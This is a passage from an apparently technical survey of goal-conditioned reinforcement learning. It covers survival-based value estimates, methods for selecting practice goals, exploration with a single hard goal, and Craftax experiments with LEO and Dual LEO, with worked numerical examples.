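If the hazards for the first three steps are 0, 0.5 and 1, the probability that the agent is still on its way after each step is 1, 0.5 and 0, so at γ = 0.9 the value is −(1 + 0.45) = −1.45. The 0-and-−1 signal gives the same value, since the agent is equally likely to collect −1 or −1.9. The method therefore computes the value that a step penalty would produce without recording any penalties. Training also uses attempts that end before reaching the goal, as evidence that arrival takes longer than the attempt lasted. But training requires knowing when an attempt reached the goal, so it depends on the radius of the goal region, which contrastive learning avoids.

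An agent trained to arrive as early as possible has no reason to slow down. The researchers therefore count an arrival only when the agent has matched the goal for k steps in a row. With k = 1 and 32 layers, the humanoid reached its target in every test but spent almost no time there, because it lunged and fell. With k = 32, it slowed down as it approached and kept its balance. In a separate test with 16 layers, the measured probability of leaving the goal after arrival fell from about 1 at k = 1 to 0.43 at k = 32. For an arm pushing a cube, k = 4 was enough to reduce that probability to about 0.30, because the cube stays in place once it comes to rest.

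The researchers compared a 32-layer survival learner with contrastive learners of up to 64 layers on 12 tasks. The survival learner did clearly better on 7, and in most of those the agent spent about 800 of the 1,000 steps at the goal. This is close to the maximum for the four-legged robot, which needs roughly 200 steps to cross a maze. The advantage was also large in a maze four times its usual dimensions, where the survival learner succeeded more than 80% of the time and the contrastive learner less than 30%. On the open-ground humanoid task, the survival learner spent nearly 600 steps at the goal, which does not improve on the 649 that Wang and colleagues reported for 64 layers.

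The method fell behind on a hard pushing task. The arm rarely touched the cube during early exploration, so relabelling mostly produced the goal of leaving the cube where it was. Attempts that never touched the cube counted as successes at that goal and provided no information about pushing.

### Distances that measure time

In September, *ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) extended the survival method by making the distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g) represent the number of steps to the goal. If the agent took τ steps to reach g, training moves the distance towards −τ log γ. At γ = 0.999, a goal 100 steps away should be at a distance of about 0.1 and one 1,000 steps away at about 1. A second loss pushes goals that the agent did not reach within 1,000 steps, and most goals from other attempts, to a distance of at least 1. In one maze, the learned distances ranked positions in nearly the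 same order as the number of steps the agent needed from each (rank correlation 0.93).

If the agent chose the action with the smallest distance, the survivorship error would return, because the distance is learned only from the times of attempts that reached the goal. The unreliable shortcut would appear to be one step from the goal and the safe route six, however often the shortcut failed. When Bohlinger and Peters tried a policy that followed the distance, it did not learn at all.

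ChronoSRL instead uses the distances to shape the network's internal representation, and makes two predictions from it. One is the distribution of arrival times, as in the survival method. The other is the probability that the agent will be inside the goal region at each future step, which drops to zero once a fall ends the episode. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the two resulting values, with more weight on the second when more of the sampled attempts end early. It also commits to two actions at a time.

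The tests compared ChronoSRL with the survival method, the contrastive learner and a contrastive learner that plans several actions at once. They covered four mazes for the four-legged robot and three humanoid tasks, with networks of 1 to 64 layers, four runs per setting and 100 million steps per run. With 8 or more layers, ChronoSRL typically matched the best competitor's final performance after about 30 million steps. In the four mazes, a 4-layer version learned faster than any competitor of any depth, and an 8-layer version reached more than 97% of its goals, compared with 34% to 92% for the competitors. These results reflect learning speed as well as ability, because Wang and colleagues had trained for longer on the three hardest mazes.

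Predicting time at the goal mattered most for the humanoid. On open ground, every method reached the target in more than 90% of episodes, but the survival method then lost over 40% of the episode to falls. Without the time prediction, ChronoSRL also overshot and fell, and its final time at the goal dropped by about 40%. The distance losses mainly sped up early learning on the hardest tasks. On the arm tasks, ChronoSRL and the survival method failed where contrastive learners made progress, again because the object seldom moves by chance.

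Bohlinger and Peters also tried a more realistic simulation of a commercial four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. When the goal was a forward speed, ChronoSRL missed it by 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for the competing methods. The two contrastive learners fell in the commanded direction, usually within about 40 steps. PPO, trained for twice as long on a reward designed by an engineer, had an error of 0.07 metres per second.

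These results required some of the hand-written guidance that reward-free training is supposed to avoid. All the methods started from a built-in trotting motion. ChronoSRL and the survival method also received penalties for undesirable movements in the form of extra time, so a step with a penalty of 0.5 counts as 1.5 steps. The ChronoSRL robot walked to its goals backwards unless a further penalty made it face forward. That penalty kept it from climbing boxes more than a few centimetres high, so the researchers removed the penalty for the climbing task, and the robot climbed the boxes backwards.

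## How the agent chooses goals to practise

An agent learns about the places it visits during its attempts. An arm that seldom touches a cube, for example, learns little about pushing it. The goals an agent practises influence where it goes, and therefore what data it collects. Åström and colleagues want their goal selection rules to favour exploration while letting the agent improve on goals it has found and keep its old skills.

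### Three rules and their weights

The wrapper comes with three goal selection rules. The uniform rule gives every possible observation the same chance. The novelty rule favours places where the agent has spent little time, and gives each cell the weight

w = 1 / (p + ε)ⁿ

Here p is the share of steps so far that the agent has spent in the cell. ε is 0.01, which keeps the weight of an unvisited cell finite, and n sets how strongly the rule favours rarely visited cells. The rule selects each cell with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all weights. In a discrete environment, each observation is its own cell. For continuous measurements, the researchers lay a grid over the observation space. The rule then picks a cell and a random point inside it.

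With n = 1, a cell that accounts for 20% of the steps has a weight of 1/0.21, or 4.8. A cell with 1% of the steps has a weight of 50, and an unvisited cell has a weight of 100. If these were the only three cells, the rule would pick the unvisited one 65% of the time. With n = 2, that would rise to 80%.

The intermediate-success rule favours goals that the agent reaches some of the time, on the view that it should learn some goals fairly well before moving on to others. Its weight is

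w = 1 / (|q − q*| + ε)ⁿ

where q is the agent's success rate for goals in the cell and q* is a target rate set by the researchers. With n = 1 and a target of 0.5, a cell with a success rate of 0.5 has a weight of 100, and one with a rate of 0.9 has a weight of 2.4. A goal the agent never reaches and a goal it always reaches both have a weight of 2.0.

A cell has no success rate until the agent has tried to reach it. Under this rule, the agent therefore also picks some cells it has visited but never aimed for, and picks them more often when there are many of them. Under both weighted rules, the agent also picks some goals uniformly at random, to avoid getting stuck on a small group of goals.

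### How the rules fail

Uniform selection wastes attempts on goals that no agent can reach. In Cliff Walking these are the ten cliff cells, 21% of the 48 cells. The novelty rule can waste even more, because an unreachable cell stays unvisited and keeps its weight of 100 forever. If the agent divided its steps evenly among the 38 reachable cells, each would have a weight of about 27.5, and the cliff cells would get 49% of the picks. The intermediate-success rule gives the cliff cells a low weight while the agent is still learning. But once the agent always reaches the other 38, all 48 cells have a weight of 2.0 and the choice is uniform again. Because the grid is so small, the agent still learned the reachable goals quickly under every rule.

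Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. With ten divisions per variable, two variables give 100 cells and ten variables give 10 billion. The agent would never visit most of the 10 billion, so the counts and success rates would be of little help in choosing goals. In a large grid, a fixed ε of 0.01 would also make the novelty rule behave almost like the uniform rule. With 10,000 evenly visited cells, for example, each cell takes 0.01% of the steps and has a weight of 99, barely less than the 100 of an unvisited cell.

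The intermediate-success rule has its own weakness in Frozen Lake, where it can favour goals the agent can no longer improve at. The ice carries the agent in the intended direction only a third of the time and sideways otherwise, so even the best policy sometimes fails. If the best possible success rate for a goal is 50%, the goal still has a weight of 100 after the agent has learned the best policy for it. Another goal, which the agent reaches 10% of the time but could learn to reach 90% of the time, has a weight of 2.4. The agent would practise the first goal 41 times as often as the second, even though only the second has room to improve. Åström and colleagues blame this bias for the rule's poor performance in Frozen Lake.

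### Goals that are neither too easy nor too hard

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) inspired the intermediate-success rule. It counted a goal as suitable if the agent's success rate was between 0.1 and 0.9. Its learner did not use hindsight relabelling, so it got no signal from a goal it never reached. With relabelling, there is less reason to avoid such goals, because a failed attempt still teaches the agent about the places it went.

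Florensa and colleagues avoided the grid by training two networks: one proposes goals, and the other learns to tell suitable goals from unsuitable ones. At the start, the first network learns to propose goals that resemble the places the untrained agent already reaches. In each round, the agent practises the proposed goals, and its success rates provide the labels for training both networks. A third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds, to prevent forgetting.

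In a maze with several paths, the average success rate over all reachable goals rose from 1.4% in round 1 to 53% in round 10 and 98% in round 100. In a harder maze with a simulated four-legged robot, only about 20% of the proposed goals were of suitable difficulty at any time, but the robot learned almost as fast as it did with a far more resource-intensive method that tested random reachable goals and kept only the suitable ones.

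The researchers also tested a point that could move only within a narrow part of a larger space. The reachable part was 20% of the space in two dimensions and, going by the sizes they give, about three millionths of it in six. Choosing goals uniformly worked badly as dimensions were added, while the learned proposals held up much better.

The method assumes that if a goal is reachable at all, some policy reaches it reliably. Florensa and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for practical robotics, but it does not hold in Frozen Lake.

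Some methods still select goals of intermediate difficulty. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) does this for agents that adapt to each new environment over several episodes, and measures difficulty only in the last episode, after the agent has had time to adapt. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* varies the starting point as well as the goal. It works outwards from both ends of a task and keeps the practice tasks that the agent can partly do. A simulated four-legged robot learned to climb a 0.7-metre box with this method, but not with any of the other methods tested that used no demonstration. However, the simulator must be able to place the robot in arbitrary states, and someone must supply an example of the goal state.

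### Practising where performance is changing

A different tradition starts from human curiosity. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed its autotelic, or goal-setting, agents in 2022. Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in their success rate. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a study Colas also worked on, use its absolute value:

progress = |success rate now − success rate earlier|

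Measuring progress as the absolute change in a goal's success rate addresses the Frozen Lake problem. A goal stuck at 50% because of slippery ice scores 0, as does an impossible goal or one the agent always reaches. A goal that has risen from 20% to 40% scores 0.2. One that has fallen from 90% to 60% scores 0.3, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting.

Success rates are noisy, though, and noise can look like progress. If the agent tries the 50% goal 20 times in each period, the two measured rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even though nothing has changed. A goal with a constant rate of 100% would show no difference. With few attempts per goal, some of the bias towards goals whose outcome depends on chance therefore remains. *TEACH* (2025), which also selects goals by learning progress, similarly criticises methods based on value estimates as too noisy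 to work well in large goal spaces.

Gaven and colleagues reduce the number of attempts needed by predicting success from the wording of a goal. Their test environment is a text game about picking up objects, growing plants and feeding animals. The agent, a small language model, had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind. A second copy of the language model learned to predict the agent's success at each goal, so results on one goal also changed the predictions for similar ones. After 500,000 episodes, the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time on every kind of possible goal. Neither choosing goals uniformly at random nor tracking success separately for each goal achieved this. A version in which experts grouped the goals learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent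 could easily avoid. Predicting success from wording depends on similar goals having similar descriptions, which is true of sentences but not of cell numbers in Cliff Walking.

### Finding new places

A rule that picks goals only from places the agent has visited sends it back to the edge of what it knows. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, try to search beyond that edge with a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. Their system, LEXA, trains two policies on these predictions. The explorer looks for states where several prediction networks disagree, which suggests that the agent has little experience there. The achiever practises reaching the states shown in images drawn at random from the replay buffer. The two policies take turns acting in the real environment, and everything they see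 goes into the buffer.

The researchers tested LEXA on 40 goal images showing robot poses, rearranged blocks and kitchen tasks such as opening a cabinet. LEXA was the first method to succeed in the kitchen environment. Good exploration alone was not enough. GCSL, which imitates relabelled attempts, learned nothing until the researchers gave it LEXA's explorer, and even then it performed poorly.

A rule from September 2026 combines novelty with reachability. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, score each candidate goal as

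score = V(s, g) / (number of visits to g)

where V is the value of reaching the goal from the current state under the 1-and-0 signal. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten moves away is worth about 0.39 at the start of the trip. If the agent has visited it five times, it scores 0.077. A goal two moves away that the agent has visited 50 times scores 0.9/50 = 0.018. An unreachable goal has a value of 0, so it scores 0 however new it is. A goal that luck limits to a 50% success rate also loses its appeal, because its visit count goes up with practice.

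The accuracy of these scores depends on the network's estimate of V. The agent therefore drops a goal during an episode if the goal's estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it. On slippery ice, for example, a slide in the wrong direction could make another goal a better choice.

Yang and colleagues report that SUN consistently beat earlier methods, including in grid worlds they designed to test how well methods handle unreachable areas and one-way moves. SUN suits a wrapper because it needs no final target and chooses candidate goals from the replay buffer, where cliff cells never appear.

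### Practising on the way to a target

An agent that will eventually have one hard task can ignore places that don't help with it. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, choose practice goals with this in mind. Their method picks the goal g, from those the agent has already reached, that maximises

α [ V(s₀, g) + βσ(s₀, g) ] + (1 − α) [ V(g, g*) + βσ(g, g*) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target. V is minus the expected number of steps between two states, so it is higher for shorter trips. Several networks estimate V, and σ measures how much their estimates differ. The first bracket favours goals that are easy to reach from the start or whose difficulty is uncertain. The second favours goals that seem close to the target or whose distance from it is uncertain.

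The table applies the rule to three invented goals, with β = 1. Goal A is near the start, B is at the edge of the explored area on the target's side, and C is equally far out in the wrong direction.

| Goal | First bracket | Second bracket | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 + 0 = −5 | −60 + 5 = −55 | −30 | −10 |
| B | −25 + 8 = −17 | −35 + 10 = −25 | −21 | −17.8 |
| C | −25 + 8 = −17 | −80 + 10 = −70 | −43.5 | −22.3 |

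The agent practises B at α = 0.5 and the easier goal A at α = 0.9. The method raises α when the agent misses too many goals and lowers it when the agent reaches too many, to keep the success rate near 50%. The printed update formula has the opposite sign, which would make the goals harder after failures. When the agent reaches its practice goal, it acts at random for the rest of the episode. The learner then trains on the stored steps with hindsight relabelling.

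Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the rule on a four-legged robot in a maze, an arm moving a cube, and a point moving through random mazes of up to six dimensions, with ten training runs for each result. They compared it with four alternatives: always commanding the target, picking evenly among reached goals, picking the rarest goals that seemed reachable, and using only the first bracket. Agents learned faster with DISCOVER than with any of these, especially on the harder version of each task.

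Direction matters because the space to search grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension of a maze into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. The rules without a direction consistently failed above three dimensions, while DISCOVER solved mazes in up to six, where solving a maze required only a 10% success rate within 50 million steps. The researchers also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of episodes needed grows with the distance to the target rather than the size of the space. One assumption is that the value functions are linear in known features, which a neural network trained on its own estimates does not guarantee.

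The sense of direction comes from the same networks that are still learning to reach goals, so it can be wrong when they generalise poorly. Training several networks also takes more computation. For a converted environment, the larger limitation is that someone has to choose the target before training, while the wrapper is meant to prepare an agent for goals that nobody has chosen yet. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that the rule can average over several possible targets, but if the targets are spread over the whole environment, direction should help much less.

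### Commanding one hard goal

All these methods assume that an agent must practise easier goals before it can reach a hard one. Liu and colleagues challenged that assumption in *A Single Goal is All You Need* by giving the agent the same hard goal in every episode. They used the contrastive learner, which doesn't calculate a reward. Three of their tasks involved a robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. The last column is an average over five training runs.

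| Task | Successes with random actions | Episodes until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

The random trials on each arm task totalled 75 million steps. With the same episode length, the contrastive learner first succeeded after roughly 0.4 to 2 million steps, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its success.

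The researchers also trained the contrastive learner on a set of human-designed goals ranging from easy to hard. Training on the single goal led to considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. This is evidence against using a fixed mixture of easy and hard goals, but the experiment did not test rules that adjust difficulty as the agent improves, such as DISCOVER.

Along the way, the arm learned simpler skills, first moving its hand, then nudging the object, and finally picking it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as flipping the lid over. The number of new positions it visited levelled off once it could reach the goal reliably. Agents trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and other chance elements of training, solved the bin task differently. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across. Another picked it up and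 dropped it gently, and a third chose between these methods depending on where the block started.

The agent still learned about many goals, because it used the single goal only to collect data. Training the policy on that goal alone as well lowered performance. The choice of learner was also crucial. With the same fixed goal, SAC rarely succeeded, even with hindsight relabelling or a hand-designed reward. The contrastive learner was much less effective when a single network scored the state, action and goal together than when it compared two lists of numbers, one representing the state and action and the other the goal.

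Liu and colleagues also gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze to test whether it would explore everywhere. The agent seemed to head for the goal and got stuck, leaving a fair number of places unvisited. One arbitrary hard goal therefore can't reliably replace a goal selection rule when the agent has to learn the whole environment.

### Why a single goal leads to exploration

Liu and colleagues could not explain why their method explored so well. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed an answer. The contrastive learner scores an action by comparing the lists φ(s, a) and ψ(g). If training makes φ(s, a) equal the average of ψ over the states that follow, the score is the average similarity between those states and the goal. The policy therefore moves the agent towards states whose lists resemble the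 goal's, even if the agent has never seen the goal.

Before training, all the lists are nearly the same, so every place resembles the goal. The agent is then trained to distinguish the visited states from one another. The part of their lists that they all share with the goal doesn't help with this, so it shrinks. As a result, places the agent has visited without success come to look less like the goal, while unvisited places still resemble it.

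Suppose every room starts with a similarity of 0.9, and failed trips reduce the left room's to 0.1. An action that leads left 80% of the time now scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and one that leads right 80% of the time scores 0.74, so the agent goes right. Once it finds the goal by some route, training moves the states on that route closer to the goal's list, and the agent repeats the route.

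Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, using a stored list of numbers for each state instead of a neural network. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal, but afterwards they became the most similar. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore does not require a neural network, but it seems to depend on compact lists that let states share features.

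The researchers also changed the lists directly. In a four-room maze, they gave one patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent then visited the patch far more, and often detoured through it even on trips that reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the negative of the goal's list, the agent avoided that room. In the same maze, drawing practice goals uniformly did not make frequently visited places look less like the goal, and the agent explored poorly.

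These interventions are strong evidence that similarity to the goal guides the agent. The mathematical account is less complete. It assumes that the goal's own list stays fixed while the others change, and that every list has length 1, which was not true in the 2024 experiments. It also doesn't guarantee how quickly the agent will find the goal.

Even the contrastive learner struggles when a task has many stages. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses the learned lists to work out its own intermediate goals, called waypoints. The method, C-Slerp, treats each list as a point on a sphere and learns a rotation that represents one stage of a plan. In a simplified two-dimensional version, if one stage turns the point by 20° and the goal lies 60° away, the point reaches the goal in three turns, so the plan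 has three stages and two waypoints. The agent aims for the farthest waypoint it seems able to reach and replans at regular intervals.

With this method, agents learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or a schedule of easier goals. Curiosity-based exploration methods never found the eight-cube tower in a billion steps. Adjusting the number of waypoints was essential, since versions with a fixed number made little progress on that tower. Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test in two mazes, always telling the agent to reach the most distant location. C-Slerp had the highest success rate in both. Of the five other methods, only the ordinary contrastive learner and one that plans over a graph of landmarks had any success.

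## Results in ordinary environments

Many of the tasks described so far came from benchmarks built for goal-reaching. Åström and colleagues ran their wrapper on environments that already had a reward, so they could compare an agent that ignored the reward with one that trained on it.

### With and without the external reward

Both groups of agents used DQN. Those trained in the converted environments practised goals chosen by one of the three goal selection rules and learned from four relabelled goals for each unaltered one. The researchers then tested these agents by telling them to reach the goal that the external reward is given for, such as the hard hill in Mountain Car, and scored them with that reward, which they had never received in training.

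| Environment | Runs per method | Training steps | Converted agents | DQN with the external reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 8 | 2 million | Reached the best route slightly sooner | Reached the best route |
| Frozen Lake | 4 | 1 million | Levelled off below the optimum, after two to three times as many steps | Levelled off below the optimum |
| Pathological Mountain Car | 8 | 10 million | Reached the hard hill sooner, but only intermittently | Reached the hard hill in 2 of 8 runs, and fairly consistently in 1 |

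On Cliff Walking, the converted agents fell off the cliff more often early in training, since a fall only delayed them. They were still the first to settle on the best route, whichever goal selection rule they used. This environment is a favourable test because the 13-move route along the edge of the cliff earns the highest possible score, −13, and is also the quickest way to the goal, cell 47.

In Frozen Lake, the external reward is 1 for reaching the last cell and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is the share of attempts that succeed. The best possible policy averages about 0.7 on the slippery ice. Neither side reached that average, and the intermediate-success rule, with its target set at 0.75, did worst.

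Training the converted agent takes two to three times as long, but may still be worthwhile for a user who wants several destinations. In one run, it learns to reach all 16 cells of the grid, while an agent trained on the external reward learns to reach one. Four destinations would require four reward-trained agents, which would take more steps in total to train, assuming the converted agent is about as good at reaching the other cells as the one in the comparison.

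Mountain Car puts an underpowered car in a valley, where it has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. In the "pathological" version, reaching the summit of the steeper hill gives a reward of 500, reaching the summit of the easier hill gives 10, and either one ends the episode. The car has to go quite far up the easier hill to build up speed for the steeper one, so a greedy agent can end the episode at the easier summit and miss the larger reward.

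The discount factor may have made this worse for the reward-trained agents. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 500 that arrives 77 steps later than a reward of 10 is worth slightly less than the 10. If the steep hill takes that much longer to climb, an agent that stops at the easy hill is correctly maximising its discounted return. Åström and colleagues do not report the length of the two routes, so this is only a possible explanation. The converted agents had a different handicap, because their goal specified the car's velocity as well as its position.

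The abstract describes the training times as "comparable", which is accurate for Cliff Walking but overstates the result for Frozen Lake. The Mountain Car comparison is inconclusive because neither approach learned to reach the hard hill reliably, and the researchers say longer runs are needed. The number of runs is also small, and success in 2 of 8 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

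The experiments provide even less evidence about which goal selection rule is best. Åström notes on the project poster that the rules are hard to evaluate because the results vary so much. Two of the rules also differed little in Mountain Car, because the grid had so many cells (10,000) that the novelty rule was nearly uniform.

### A steady average made of unsteady goals

Åström and colleagues also tracked how well the agents reached many other goals during training. On Cliff Walking, the agents learned the best route to every reachable cell at nearly the same time, and average success rose to its ceiling of 79%. On Frozen Lake, the average levelled off quickly, but success on individual goals swung widely in the single run shown in detail. Mountain Car has infinitely many goals, so the researchers tested a spread-out sample. Average success was still rising slowly at the end of training,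 and success on individual goals was again very unstable.

Averaging hides much of this movement. If success on each of 16 goals swings independently by about 20 percentage points, the average swings by only 20/√16 = 5 points. A user who commands one goal gets the success rate the agent had on that goal when training stopped, which may be unusually low. Saving the network whenever it does well on a particular goal would help only if somebody knows in advance which goal will matter.

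Chance is one possible cause of the unsteady success rates in Frozen Lake. If an unchanging policy reached a goal half the time, its success rate measured over ten attempts would typically be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction. But success rates were just as unsteady in Mountain Car, where the only randomness is a small variation in where the car starts, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

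A second possible cause is forgetting. The replay buffer may discard the experience that taught the agent a goal, or training on other goals may overwrite what the network had learned. The buffer held a million steps, the full length of Frozen Lake training, so only overwriting could have caused forgetting there. By the end of Mountain Car training, the buffer held only the last tenth of the agent's experience. Cliff Walking agents lost half their experience, yet their results were stable, perhaps because they revisited the whole small grid so often.

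DQN training may also be unstable, since it calculates its targets from its own changing estimates. Long routes make this worse. With a signal of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95, a goal 14 moves away, the farthest on the Cliff Walking grid, is worth 0.51. A goal 100 moves away is worth 0.006, and wasting one move lowers that by only 0.0003, so a tiny error in the network's estimates can change which action ranks first. In a deterministic environment, one different action may make the agent fail every time at a goal it used to reach every time.

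Åström and colleagues do not determine the cause. Freezing the network and testing it several hundred times on the same goals would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Repeating the Mountain Car runs with a buffer large enough to hold all 10 million steps would show how much is due to discarded experience.

Hindsight bias may also have affected the Frozen Lake results, since relabelling can make risky moves look safer than they are, but the study did not test for it. The bias would be more likely to cause a lasting preference for bad routes than swings from one test to the next. It also cannot fully explain why the agents fell short of 0.7, because the reward-trained agents, which used no relabelling, fell short too.

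### A survival game with 512 goals

Matthews and colleagues tried goal-conditioning in a much larger world, the survival game Craftax, where the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures and descends through dungeons. Their goals are hand-written conditions instead of observations, and the code can check each condition directly from an observation. The goals range from holding one piece of wood to reaching the lowest dungeon floor, with 512 in the full game and 136 in a simpler version, Craftax-Classic.

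Most attempts miss the commanded goal, but the agent can still use each step to learn about hundreds of other goals. Relabelling each step with a few goals would leave out the rest, so Matthews and colleagues update the estimates for every goal after every step, as Kaelbling did with tables in 1993. They call the method LEO, short for Learning Everything all at Once.

LEO's network takes only the observation as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, whereas an ordinary goal-conditioned network also takes the goal as an input. With 512 goals and 43 actions, LEO's network outputs 22,016 values. To pursue a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest of that goal's 43 values.

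After a step from s to s′, each goal g has its own target:

target(g) = 1 if s′ satisfies g, and otherwise γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

The loss adds up the squared errors for all goals:

loss = Σ [ target(g) − Q(s, a, g) ]²

Suppose the agent picks up its second piece of wood while standing next to a tree. With γ = 0.99 and invented values for the next state, that one step gives these targets and 508 others.

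| Goal | Satisfied? | Best value in the next state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold two pieces of wood | Yes | Not needed | 1 |
| Stand next to a tree | Yes | Not needed | 1 |
| Hold one stone | No | 0.40 | 0.396 |
| Reach the first dungeon floor | No | 0.05 | 0.0495 |

The commanded goal affects which steps the agent takes but does not appear in the loss. The update should therefore avoid hindsight bias, because it never uses the outcome of an attempt to select goals, but Matthews and colleagues did not test this.

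LEO is fast enough to be practical because it processes all the goals together. It ran 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Copying each step 512 times and relabelling every copy would have been 264 times slower than LEO, so the researchers left that version out of their results.

LEO's Q-values often grew without limit, which can happen when an agent learns about so many goals from steps taken for other purposes. The researchers stopped this by passing every Q-value through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns.

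### Why easy goals suffer, and a second network

The researchers compared LEO with PPO and with PQN, a form of Q-learning that does not need a frozen copy of the network, running PQN both with and without HER. Each method trained for a billion steps, with five runs. The agent practised only goals it had already reached. When it reached a goal, it received a new one and carried on in the same world.

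On the full game, LEO did much better than PPO and both versions of PQN. On Craftax-Classic, it did better than plain PQN but worse than PQN with HER. PPO also did well there, although it learned only from the commanded goal. The number of goals seems to matter. When the researchers trained agents on random subsets of the 512 goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the set grew, while LEO's stopped falling at about 150 goals.

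Training on more goals can also make agents better at a particular one. Agents got better at making a stone pickaxe as the set of goals grew, probably because some of the added goals were intermediate steps towards it.

LEO often did worse than the simpler methods on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to its network having to prepare answers for all 512 goals, although the agent uses only one. With limited capacity, those answers are less precise than if the network received the goal as an input and could use all its calculations for that goal.

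Their remedy, Dual LEO, trains an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside the LEO network on the same experience. In the Q-learning version, the agent acts on a weighted average of the two:

0.3 × LEO's value + 0.7 × the other network's value

Suppose the other network has not been trained on any successes for a goal, so its values for moving left and right are both near 0. If LEO gives left 0.2 and right 0.1, the weighted averages are 0.06 and 0.03, and the agent goes left. Once that leads to some successes, the other network starts to learn. If it later gives left 0.6 and right 0.9, the averages become 0.48 and 0.66, so the agent goes right, even if LEO's values have not changed.

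Early in training, LEO's network learned a poor way to reach the goal of holding one piece of coal. The second network learned from LEO's successes and was much better at it by the end. Without LEO, the same kind of network never learned to collect coal. In separate tests of the two networks on Craftax-Classic after 50 million steps, only LEO's network could reach the nine goals with the lowest success rates above zero, while the other network did better on most of the goals the agent had nearly mastered.

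A second version of Dual LEO uses PPO to choose actions and adds a loss that pushes its policy towards LEO's preferred action. It performed best in both games, by a small margin in Craftax-Classic and a large one in the full game.

Checking every goal could take a lot of computation in other environments, so the researchers also tried updating only a random share of the goals at each step. LEO got steadily worse as that share shrank, but the Q-learning version of Dual LEO did about as well with 60% of the goals as with all of them.

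LEO needs a finite list of goals, so for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the researchers laid a grid over the floor and replaced each target with the nearest grid point. LEO beat the other methods in the smaller of two mazes and roughly matched the best of them in the larger one. However, LEO loses much of its speed advantage on robots with continuous movements, because updating the policy for every goal cut training speed by about 70%.

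### Which goals the agents could reach

The table gives success rates for the Q-learning version of Dual LEO after a billion steps. The rates for standing next to something are averages over the four directions.

| Goal | Craftax-Classic | Full Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one piece of coal | 98% | 57% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 91% | 87% |
| Stand next to iron | 95% | 23% |
| Hold one piece of iron | 0% | 1% |
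| Make an iron pickaxe | 0% | 0% |
| Stand next to a diamond | 35% | 1.5% |
| Reach the first dungeon floor | Not in this version | 20% |
| Reach the second dungeon floor | Not in this version | 0% |

The agent's average success rate over all the goals is about 75% in Craftax-Classic and a little under 20% in the full game. Both averages depend heavily on which conditions the researchers listed as goals. For example, holding each number of saplings from one to nine counts as a separate goal, and the agent reached each of these nine goals at least 98% of the time.

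In Craftax-Classic, the agent made a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts and stood next to iron in 95%, but it almost never collected iron, which requires doing both in that order. Success on separate goals is therefore weak evidence that the agent can combine them.

These rates are also averages over five runs, so they cannot show whether success on individual goals rose and fell during a run, as it did in Frozen Lake.

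### Agents trained on the game's own reward

Matthews and colleagues did not train an agent on Craftax's own reward for comparison. Other studies did, but with different networks and learning methods, so their results are only roughly comparable. They also measure how much an agent achieves in one episode rather than how often it reaches a goal on command.

In Craftax-Classic, the player receives an external reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, such as making a tool. It also gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained a PPO agent with memory on this reward for a billion steps. The agent reliably completed every achievement except collecting a diamond, which it did fairly often, and eating a plant, which it rarely did. The achievements it reliably completed included making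 both iron tools, which Dual LEO never learned to do in the same number of steps.

One likely reason is that the external reward is given for each stage on the way to iron. An agent with the goal of holding iron gets no reward for making the pickaxe first, even though it has practised that as a separate goal. The designer's list of achievements contains useful information about what to learn first, which the agent in the converted version has to work out itself.

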